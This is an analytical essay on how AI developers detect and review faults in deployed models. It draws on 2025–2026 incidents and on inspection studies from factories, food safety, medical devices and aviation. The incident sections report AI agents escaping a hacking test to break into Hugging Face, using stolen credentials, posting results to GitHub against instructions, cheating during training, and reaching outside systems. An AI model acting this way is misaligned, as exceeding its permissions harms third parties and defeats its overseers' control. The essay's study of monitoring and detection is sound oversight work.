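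A routine change to the servers could similarly switch off a safety filter for 0.8% of requests. Most users would never notice, and those who did might welcome the change. Anthropic took about three weeks to start investigating a fault that annoyed paying customers, so it might take longer to notice a filter failure that didn't annoy them.

### When agents reached outside systems

The best-known incidents of 2026 did not involve public products. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. They got in on July 11, and Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

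On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the break-in public. The company knew that an AI system had carried it out, but not which model or whose. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 19, one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about activity inside the company's network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had taken. They contacted Hugging Face again on July 20 and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on July 21.

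Counted from the break-in, the detection lag was nine days. But OpenAI had received several earlier warnings about its agents:

- **Around May 26:** an internal team noticed that agents had been using the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and decided that they didn't need to stop it.
- **July 5:** after an outage, staff found that someone had taken control of an internal software service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials.
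- **July 7:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI took 55 days, counted from May 26, to recognise how serious the problem was. The company has conceded that some early signals could have led to a quicker response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The June alert shows that the response can fail even when monitoring works. Commercial pressure may have had nothing to do with this failure. Suspicious activity is normal in a test that asks a model to hack, so staff who traced an alert to such a test already had an innocent explanation for it. Another team had also seen the agents exchanging messages in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the messages or why they mattered. Vaughan found that information failed to reach decision-makers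 at NASA in the same way.

In August, OpenAI changed how it responds to its most serious alerts. If the teams on call can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule might not have stopped the test on June 27, because the staff thought they understood what was happening. OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must report to more senior colleagues, and deciding who has the authority to stop a test. Those changes seem more likely to help in a similar case.

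Outside investigators could check only part of this history. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine events from July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the break-in but not the warnings in May and June, so the public account of those warnings comes largely from OpenAI, which deserves some credit for publishing them. METR has since proposed that investigators be able to interview staff, read complete records and run the models themselves, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It also considers narrower early investigations useful, since they can establish basic facts sooner.

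The incident is weak evidence about the risk from ChatGPT itself, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and one of the two models was a research prototype it never meant to release. In its own experiments, run after the incident, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it.

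A less serious OpenAI case took much longer to become public. An unreleased model posted its test results on GitHub after OpenAI had told it to keep them private. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI disclosed this on July 20, apparently at least ten weeks after it happened. The company had already withdrawn the model from internal use, and later restored it with better safeguards. Before the disclosure, it had publicly celebrated the same model's success in mathematics without mentioning the problem.

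Anthropic found its own cases only because it reviewed past tests. Claude models had gained access to three organisations' real systems during hacking tests that Anthropic wrongly believed were sealed off from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incident to April. Anthropic began the review on July 23, after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By July 24 it had found all three incidents. It notified the organisations on July 27 and told the public on July 30.

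The records had been available since April, and Anthropic needed about a day to search them once it decided to. An occasional spot check would probably have missed the incidents. They involved six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including any of them. Anthropic would have needed to read about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance. It concluded that live monitoring, more thorough reading of its records and a careful check of the internet connections beforehand could all have helped.

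### Where the time went

| Case | Began | Developer noticed | Contained | Developer told the public | Detection lag | First to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | April 24, 2025 | By April 27 | April 29 | April 29 | 3 days | Users and OpenAI's staff |
| Claude: requests sent to wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | Late August | September 4–18 | September 9 | About 3 weeks | Users |
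| Claude: stray characters | August 25, 2025 | By September 2 | September 2 | September 17 | Up to 8 days | Unclear |
| Claude: likely words overlooked | August 25 or 26, 2025 | By September 4 | September 4–12 | September 9 | Up to 10 days | Unclear; users for one model |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | July 20 | July 13, by Hugging Face | July 21 | 9 days, or 55 from the first warning | Hugging Face |
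| OpenAI model on GitHub | By mid-May 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | July 20, 2026 | Unclear; disclosed after 10 weeks or more | Unclear |
| Claude in three organisations' systems | April 2026 or later | July 23–24 | July 23 | July 30 | About 12–16 weeks for the earliest | Anthropic |

Most of the delay came before the developers understood they had a serious problem. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after making the connection, and Anthropic published its three cases within a week of finding them. The GitHub case is probably an exception, since OpenAI had already responded to it internally.

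It is hard to give a single date for containment. OpenAI took its first containment measures on July 20, but did not report shutting down all use of the prototype's family of models until July 23. On July 29 it found another version still running.

Users, a victim, security alerts and a special search uncovered these problems. As far as the companies' accounts show, no scheduled safety review found any of them. Like the earlier calculation, this supports using triggers as well as fixed dates for reviews. But it is unfair to judge scheduled reviews by incidents alone. If a review finds a fault before it hurts anyone, the developer may fix it without telling the public, and the case will never appear in a table like this.

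### The pauses and the shelved release

Both companies stopped some work after July. After Anthropic halted hacking tests, it temporarily paused training, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents.

OpenAI's response was longer and came in stages. Immediately after the attack, it paused research-cluster work that let advanced models run code or reach the internet, then let each kind of work resume separately. It stopped all training and use of the research prototype on July 25. On August 7, it paused internal work on Astra, its next major model, until that work met stricter security rules, according to Infosecurity Magazine. On August 18, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it intended to release and said its largest planned training run was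 still on hold. It wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after another escape. It then cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the version already on sale. etnet's *【ＡＩ】OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, who works on OpenAI's safety systems, said the new version had become worse at staying within the limits of what users had authorised and at telling them what kind of work it had done, and was not good enough at either.

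On November 17 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in place of a release it had scrapped. By then it had resumed training its most capable systems, this time without internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

These responses took staff time as well as computing. An OpenAI employee who works on agent safety wrote that the previous few months had been "hell" for the safety team, and that he had missed his sister's wedding. If the people who investigate incidents also review existing products, many incidents in a short period could delay those reviews. A developer can avoid this by keeping some reviewers off incident work, but an emergency will usually seem more important than a routine review.

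### Did safety come before revenue?

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence in these cases that a review can override revenue. In September 2026, the company gave up the planned launch of an update because its tests found a problem with how the model behaved, although customers had not yet suffered from it. OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic at the time and falling behind its own revenue targets. By contrast, in April 2025 it had launched the flattering update despite its testers' unease because user metrics were good.

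The delay may have cost OpenAI roughly $120–320 million in sales. Its annualized revenue was close to $50 billion, or about $137 million a day, so if the new version would have raised sales by 5%, each day of delay cost about $7 million. The replacement arrived between 17 and 47 days after the planned release, depending on when in October that would have been. The 5% is a guess, and some customers may have waited and spent the money later. The loss is still large enough that a manager under pressure to meet a sales target would notice it.

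But the delay was fairly short, and OpenAI kept selling the previous version. The replacement came out days before Anthropic's shares began trading, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Competition may therefore have affected when the delay ended, even if it didn't prevent the delay. Both versions' results on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed would help show whether it did.

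The timing also supports a less flattering explanation, that companies put safety ahead of revenue only after a public failure. In early July, before anyone outside knew of a problem, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service, and it resumed its hacking tests within two days. After the attack became public, OpenAI blocked that testing entirely and paused much of its other work for weeks. Anthropic didn't search its old records until OpenAI had disclosed its incident. All the large pauses came after July 21.

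Part of the explanation is probably that the attack gave OpenAI new information. A company that learns its models can break into another business ought to become more cautious, and would do so even if nobody else found out. But some of the most important information was available earlier. OpenAI knew by July 5 that agents could take over one of its own systems, and some of its staff had known since May that agents could get onto the internet.

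The withdrawal of the model that posted to GitHub is a partial exception. OpenAI stopped using the model internally before disclosing the incident, and an employee who posts as Roon described this as sacrificing the company's own research speed. OpenAI lost some useful work but no sales, because customers had never had access to the model.

Both explanations therefore seem partly right. OpenAI's review delayed a valuable product, but the delay came two months after a famous attack and days after the company disclosed another escape. In a year without such incidents, the same test result might have led to a different decision. Amodei described Anthropic's later delay as proactive, but it too followed the company's own incidents.

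OpenAI's new procedures could make future decisions depend less on recent headlines. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public, and it says its requirements slow releases. A delay when no recent incident was embarrassing the company would be stronger evidence that the procedures work. Outsiders would probably learn of such a delay only if OpenAI chose to tell them.

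### Incidents that nobody found

A list of known incidents leaves out the ones that nobody noticed, which affects almost every conclusion drawn from it. Someone compiling the table above on July 20, 2026 would have had no reason to include Anthropic's tests, although all three break-ins had already happened, and the average detection lag would have looked shorter. Problems that take a year to discover are especially likely to be missing from a list of recent cases.

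Victims can't be relied on to notice intrusions themselves. Hugging Face noticed its intruder with the help of AI that searches its security records. But Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations that its models had entered, and neither had noticed. A small company with no security team would be even less likely to notice. A victim that does notice may not be able to tell who was responsible, as Hugging Face couldn't at first.

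People also find more incidents when they look harder. A week after its first disclosure, OpenAI reported that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. By reading old training records, it also found that cheating had become more common over the training runs before the attack. Anthropic encouraged other developers to search their own records, and Axios reports that Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing. More capable models may have caused more incidents that summer, but companies were also finding a larger share of them, so the cluster of reports doesn't prove that incidents had suddenly become more common.

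Ranking companies by how many incidents they report is risky because some companies find a larger share of their incidents than others. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents in a year and finds a quarter of them, while another has 10 and finds 80%. The first reports five and the second reports eight, so the safer and more watchful company looks worse. If customers or regulators punish companies for reporting more incidents, both have a reason to search less.

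A developer can estimate how many cases it is missing by running two separate searches of the same records. Suppose an automated search finds six incidents, a team of specialists finds four, and two incidents are on both lists. The automated search found half of the specialists' cases, so it probably found about half of all cases. That suggests a total of about 12. The two searches found eight between them, so they missed about four. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method works only if the searches are independent. If both tend to miss the same kind of incident, for example because the agent left no record, the estimate will be too low.

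The problem is worse for public products, because most people who could notice a fault have no access to the records. Users could see that ChatGPT had begun to flatter them, but not that it was giving a few strangers dangerous advice.

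## What studies of inspection in other industries found

A randomised trial can test whether a different kind of review would have caught a fault sooner, which incident records can't settle. Researchers running such a trial change how auditors are paid or how often inspectors visit at some sites but not others. Nobody seems to have run one at an AI developer. Economists have run two in Indian factories, and other researchers have studied food inspectors and medical devices without an experiment.

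### Auditors the factory doesn't choose

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor, who measures their air and water pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm can audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files false reports can lose its certificate. But the factory chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a textile plant, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

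The researchers and the regulator put a random half of 473 plants under a different audit system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

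Auditors reported that 7% of the plants that still hired their own auditors exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that would pass while still looking plausible. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants that hadn't hired it. So the improvement didn't come from better firms joining the trial.

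About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

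Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because plants only slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by a factor of ten, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it couldn't measure how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't assign it at random. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeat checks give an auditor only a weak reason to be honest if leniency still wins the next contract, and an auditor can keep a higher fee without reporting more accurately. An AI developer that paid its auditors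 through a common fund but still chose them would be trying something the trial didn't test.

AI developers mostly choose and pay their own outside assessors, so the same conflict of interest exists in AI. But an assessment of a model is harder to check than a measurement of emissions. The limit for particles is fixed at 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team can measure the same chimney with the same instrument ten days later. Two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is, and the developer may have changed the model within those ten days.

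Repeat checks could still work for narrower claims. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's tests on a saved copy of the model, or recheck the share of traffic the developer says it monitors. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because the trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, while only a handful of organisations can assess a leading AI model, and they specialise in different things. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should probably last more than a year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business. This is surely true of AI.

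### Twice as many visits

The same group ran a second trial in Gujarat alongside the first, on the regulator's own inspections. They doubled the rate of inspection for one group of plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random, but the plants' compliance improved only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

In the 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants in the programme were more than twice as likely as others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking the rules. The programme therefore succeeded by the usual administrative measures, but the regulator was no more likely to find the extreme polluters, with emissions at least five times the limit. A company that judged its reviews by the number completed and the minor problems found would have called this programme a success.

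The extra visits did little because they went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to inspect, it concentrated on the plants it suspected of polluting. Half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while the ones it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate comes from a simulation built on the trial's data, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits had little effect.

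Doubling the number of reviews halves the time a fault goes unnoticed only if every review is equally likely to find the fault and someone then fixes it. Neither was true in Gujarat, where most of the extra visits had no extreme violations to find and the regulator rarely punished small violations severely.

Suppose an AI developer has 200 products, ten of them with a serious fault, and enough staff for 20 extra reviews. If it picks the products at random, it finds one fault on average. If it picks products that are three times as likely as average to be faulty, it finds three. But if it reviews only the products it suspects, it learns nothing about the rest, and its suspicions may rest on poor information, as Duflo and colleagues found the Gujarat regulator's did. If the developer picked 15 products by judgement and five at random, it would find about 2.5 faults and have a small check on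 its suspicions.

A developer ought to be better than the regulator at picking targets, because it holds the usage records for its own products. But the regulator didn't earn money from the dirtiest factories, and a developer may earn most of its revenue from the product that most needs a review, which gives it a motive to avoid reviewing that product. The discretion that helped in Gujarat could just as easily steer an AI company's reviewers away from its best sellers. Past results are also a better guide to a factory than to a model, because a plant with a bad boiler in March probably still has it in June, while a single update can change a model's weaknesses.

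### Inspectors at the end of the day

Adding reviews without adding reviewers has its own drawback. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel analysed thousands of food-safety inspections and found that after inspectors visited a business with poor or worsening compliance, they cited more violations at the next one.

Inspectors also found fewer violations later in their shifts and worked faster when they were running past their usual hours, according to agri007's *Meat inspection varies* (2018), a blog post about the research. The sample was large, with Ibanez and Toffel's online supplement listing 5,328 inspections that came first in an inspector's day and 3,618 that came second.

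Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* (2018) reports an estimate that, with simple changes to schedules, American inspectors could find hundreds of thousands more violations a year, which could prevent 19 million illnesses. I would not rely on the illness figure. It extends results from one sample to the whole country, and it can only be right if businesses fix the violations inspectors cite and those violations were making people ill. The underlying study is also not an experiment, so some of the difference between early and late visits could be due to the kind of business inspectors visit last.

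Reviewers of flagged conversations at an AI company probably tire in the same way. Suppose they recognise 80% of harmful conversations when fresh and 72% when overworked. Out of 1,000 harmful conversations, they would report 720 instead of 800, and the product would look 10% safer although it hadn't changed. Growth makes this more likely if flagged conversations increase faster than the company hires reviewers.

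Developers can check the consistency of reviews more easily than food inspectors can, because a transcript stays the same while a kitchen changes between inspections. A company can give the same transcript to one reviewer at nine in the morning and another at six in the evening, then compare their answers. Software also does much of the reviewing in AI, and fatigue doesn't affect it, though it may consistently miss the same kind of harm.

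### Recalls of medical AI

Medical devices that use AI, such as programs that look for tumours in scans, are the closest of these products to a chatbot. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 1,357 of them by August 2026, according to an article from that month, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. It cleared most of them through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market but doesn't require testing it on patients first.

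Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls, and 43% of those recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. A few products with many recalls weigh heavily in the 43% figure. Of the 950 devices, 3.4% had a first recall within a year and 8.2% within five years. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the numbers.

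In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 43 of the 903 devices on a slightly different list had been recalled. Half of those recalls came within 458 days (about 15 months) of authorisation.

Lee and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how review frequency might change as a product ages. The yearly rate of first recalls is about 3.4% in the first year, 1.6% in the next two and 0.9% in the two after that. By the square-root rule for changing risk, reviews in the first year should be about one and a half times as frequent as in the second and third, and nearly twice as frequent as in the fourth and fifth. The true decline could be steeper, because recall dates show when somebody found and acted on a fault, not when it began. For a chatbot, age would also be counted from the latest major update.

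Both groups asked whether devices with clinical testing did better. Ren and colleagues' raw counts suggest that they did:

| Devices | Number | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information on studies missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

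The threefold gap between the first two rows shrinks once Ren and colleagues adjust for other differences between the devices. They estimate that a typical device with no reported safety problems has a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The plausible ranges, 1.2–12.7% and 1.6–16.8%, overlap almost completely. Lee and colleagues found a stronger link, with the odds of a recall 2.8 times as high for devices without validation (the 95% range is 1.6 to 4.7). The two groups used much the same devices and recalls, so their results don't independently confirm each other.

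The existence of a clinical study is also little evidence of its quality. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that, of the 13 recalled devices with a clinical study, only four had published details of the study's design.

Lee and colleagues found that companies listed on the stock market made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. After adjustment, a listed company's device had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, with a range from 2.4 to 14.6. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch faster, and call for more research. Other differences could also explain the result. Listed companies probably sell more units, so more doctors could notice a fault, and they may have larger complaints departments.

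All these studies depend on somebody noticing and reporting a problem. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports to the FDA about AI devices from 2010 to 2023 in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. None of the reports included the location of the event, and 73% did not record whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices generally. Two reports recorded a death, but neither description indicated that the device had caused it.

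The form also fits AI failures poorly, because it offers three categories: malfunction, injury and death. A program that works well at the hospital where its makers trained it and badly at another has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, and neither has one that slowly becomes less accurate as the patients change. Most of the reports concerned just two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and an app that reads blood sugar. Babic and colleagues caution that this may only mean the makers of those products are unusually diligent about reporting.

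*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that makers had recalled 5.8% of AI devices, a lower rate than for other devices cleared by the same route. The lower rate could mean that AI devices are safer or that their faults are harder to see.

For AI developers, the most useful evidence here is the early recalls and the badly fitting form. A complaints system built around crashes and injuries would miss a chatbot whose advice gradually gets worse. The recall rates don't apply to chatbots, because a device that reads heart scans has one purpose and a later test can prove its diagnosis wrong, while a chatbot has thousands of uses and often no agreed right answer. A chatbot's developer can also correct it overnight. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that weren't labelled as recalls, and nearly every correction at an AI company would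 be an update like that.

### Employees who certify their employer's product

The FDA examines devices itself or through an accredited third party, but the US aviation regulator has long let manufacturers' own employees do part of the certification work on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acting on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The transport committee of the US House of Representatives investigated the crashes and reported in September 2020.

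The committee described intense pressure on Boeing to keep to its schedule and compete with Airbus's new A320neo. It also criticised the conflict of interest facing employees who represented the regulator while Boeing paid them. Some of these employees knew of a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software, with potentially catastrophic results, but the regulator didn't hear about it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

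An inquiry into a disaster is weaker evidence than a controlled trial. The manufacturer's employees did the same kind of work on aircraft that never crashed, and the committee had no comparison group of aircraft for which the regulator did all the work itself. Delegation has an advantage, since a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than a visiting official could.

Like Boeing, AI developers have expert staff, a close rival and a launch date, but they mostly lack the safeguards that aviation had. Boeing's reviewers had a formal duty to a regulator, which had detailed standards for aircraft and could ground the fleet, as it did in March 2019. When an AI company's staff review a chatbot, they usually judge it against thresholds the company wrote and report only to the company. A developer may also never learn about harm its chatbot did, whereas a plane crash is impossible to overlook.

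## Measures that could show reviews are slipping

When the regulator in Gujarat doubled its inspections of some factories, it cited them more often but was no more likely to find the worst polluters. An AI developer that judges its safety work by the number of reviews it completes could likewise do more reviews without getting better at finding the most serious problems. Using several indicators together makes this kind of error less likely, if the reader knows how each one can be wrong.

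### Eleven indicators

The indicators below cover timeliness, coverage, depth, effect, independence and changes to the rules. A planted test case is a known problem that somebody hides among real cases to see whether reviewers notice it. One example is an invented conversation in which a customer plans a fraud.

| Indicator | Formula | Data needed | Can outsiders calculate it? | Innocent explanation for a bad value | How to game it |
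|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateness | Publication date minus promised date | Both dates | Yes, if the promise had a date | Extra days improved the tests | Publish a thin review on time |
| Releases per full review | Releases ÷ full reviews in the same period | Release and review dates | Roughly | Most releases were small | Call a short check a full review |
| Age of last review, weighted by use | Sum of each model's share of use × days since its last full review | Review dates and usage shares | No | An old model hasn't changed | Give popular models a brief check |
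| Models and products in scope | Number reviewed ÷ number deployed | Complete lists of both | Partly | The rest are low-risk | List several products as one |
| Volume reviewed | Conversations reviewed ÷ all conversations | Review records and a separate total | No | Better targeting needs a smaller sample | Count a quick scan as a review |
| Expert hours per release | Expert hours ÷ releases | Time records | No | Software now does some of the work | Count staff who aren't experts |
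| Planted cases found | Cases found ÷ cases planted | Results of blind tests | No | This year's cases were harder | Plant easy cases |
| Reviews that change a decision | Reviews that changed a decision ÷ all reviews | Plans before and after each review | Rarely | The products were already safe | Propose a bolder launch, then scale it back |
| Age of unfixed findings | Today's date minus date found, for each open finding | List of open findings | No | Some repairs are difficult | Relabel a fault as an accepted risk |
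| Problems first found by outsiders | Problems outsiders found first ÷ all known problems | Who found each problem, and when | Partly | Outsiders have good access | Give outsiders less access |
| Loosened rules | Commitments loosened within 90 days of when they would apply | Dated versions of the rules | Yes, if old versions survive | First use exposed a bad rule | Loosen the rule earlier |

Outsiders can calculate only lateness, releases per review and loosened rules with much confidence. All three depend on published dates and documents, which a company under pressure can keep in order with fairly little effort. Both measures of depth require internal records.

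Suppose one model handles 70% of a developer's use and had its last full review 30 days ago. Another handles 20% and was reviewed 100 days ago, and an old model handles the other 10% and was reviewed 300 days ago. The weighted age of these reviews is 0.7 × 30 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.1 × 300, or 71 days, while the simple average is 143. The weighted age better reflects what most users experience. But a model with 1% of use could go another year without a review and add less than four days to it, and criminals might prefer that model. The developer should therefore also report the longest time any of its current models has gone without a full review.

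A developer's average time to fix a fault can hide long delays, because it includes only the faults the developer has fixed. If a developer fixes nine faults in ten days each and leaves a tenth open for 300 days, its average is still ten days. The age of the oldest open fault would show the delay.

### Anthropic's releases and Risk Reports in 2026

Anthropic publishes enough dates for a rough calculation of releases per review. It published its first Risk Report in February 2026, under a policy that took effect on February 24, and its second on August 14. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) dates the introduction of Mythos Preview to April, and a copy of Anthropic's Transparency Hub gives the same month for Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 is dated May 28. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a notice that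 dates Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to June 9, and Anthropic's release notes give September 1 for version 5.1 of both. Version 5.2 followed on November 9.

| Release | Date in 2026 | First Risk Report due to cover it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early February | February | Under 4 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | August 14 | 15–19 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | August 14 | 15–19 weeks |
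| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28 | August 14 | 11 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9 | August 14 | 9 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | Next report, due by February 14, 2027 | Up to 24 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | Next report, due by February 14, 2027 | Up to 14 weeks |

The table lists seven launches and ten models, or 3.5 launches and five models per Risk Report. The true ratios are higher because the table leaves out Opus 5 and the Sonnet models, among others. The two reports were 167 to 171 days apart, depending on the exact day in February. The next report will come 184 days after the last one if Anthropic uses all the time it has.

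A ratio of 3.5 launches per Risk Report doesn't show that Anthropic reviews its models too rarely, because the company also publishes a system card with every release. The card for Opus 4.8 includes tests related to chemical and biological weapons, automated research and misalignment, which the Risk Reports also cover. On February 10, Anthropic published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. If each launch had one system card, counting all these documents as reviews gives ten reviews for seven launches, or 0.7 launches per review. But system cards mostly report tests from before release, so they contain little about what happens once customers have the model. Either definition of a review is defensible as long as it stays the same from year to year.

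The ratio also treats all launches as equal. According to the Opus 4.8 card, the model did not go beyond Anthropic's most capable one, so it probably needed less new review than Mythos Preview did. The waits can also overstate how long customers had access to a model before its report. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from June 12 to July 1 to comply with export controls, so customers couldn't use them for 19 of the 66 days before the August report. Risk Reports began in 2026, so we can't compare the ratio with earlier years to see whether it is rising.

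None of these dates measures how thorough a review was, and page counts aren't a reliable measure either. The August report has 186 pages and the February report a little over 100, but the extra pages could reflect more thorough work, a longer list of problems, or wordier drafting.

### A complete scan of an incomplete total

A coverage figure, the share of conversations that are reviewed, can be wrong because the total leaves some conversations out. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not work on the platforms where about 50,000 vetted contractors gave feedback on its models. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, a setting meant only for staff had switched off both the filters and the record-keeping. As a result, 133 million conversations never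 reached any monitoring system.

If Anthropic had calculated its coverage from its monitoring records, those conversations would have been missing from both the total and the monitored part. A developer that monitors all of its one billion recorded conversations, but doesn't know about another 133 million, would report coverage of 100% when the true figure is 88%. Taking the total from a separate source, such as the servers' count of requests, would be safer.

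After finding the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to scan all the conversations. The scan flagged 1,197 of them. Of those, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 62 received a close reading. Coverage was 100% if a scan by a model counts as review, but about one conversation in two million if only a close reading counts. Anthropic found no clear malicious use, and The Next Web reports that the company thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

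How reassuring that is depends on how many dangerous conversations the scan would have caught. If Anthropic had mixed in 100 planted cases and the scan had flagged 95, the clean result would be fairly strong evidence, but it would be much weaker if the scan had flagged only 40. Outsiders can help with such tests. METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents, and found weaknesses that METR thought would be very hard for current models to exploit.

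### On time with half the hours

Reviews can stay on schedule while becoming less thorough. For example, a developer might promise two full reviews a year of everything it has deployed, then release twice as many models in the second year without hiring more reviewers.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full reviews completed | 2 | 2 |
| Days late | 0 | 0 |
| Deployed models in scope | 100% | 100% |
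| Releases | 4 | 8 |
| Expert hours | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Expert hours per release | 1,000 | 500 |
| Planted cases found | 80 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| Real faults present | 20 | 40 |
| Real faults found | 16 | 22 |
| Real faults missed | 4 | 18 |

The faults that reviewers missed rose from 4 in the first year to 18 in the second, but the developer wouldn't know this. Lateness and scope would show no change. The number of faults found rose from 16 to 22, so a manager could present the second year as more productive. Another manager could claim that the models had become safer, because faults found per release fell from 4 to 2.75.

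The doubling of releases per review from two to four is a useful warning, but smaller releases could explain it. Expert hours per release is a better measure, though a drop in hours would also be misleading if new software had taken over routine work and reviewers still found 80 of the 100 planted cases. The two depth measures need to be read together, because the number of planted cases found shows whether a change in hours made reviews less effective.

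### Whether anyone acts on a review

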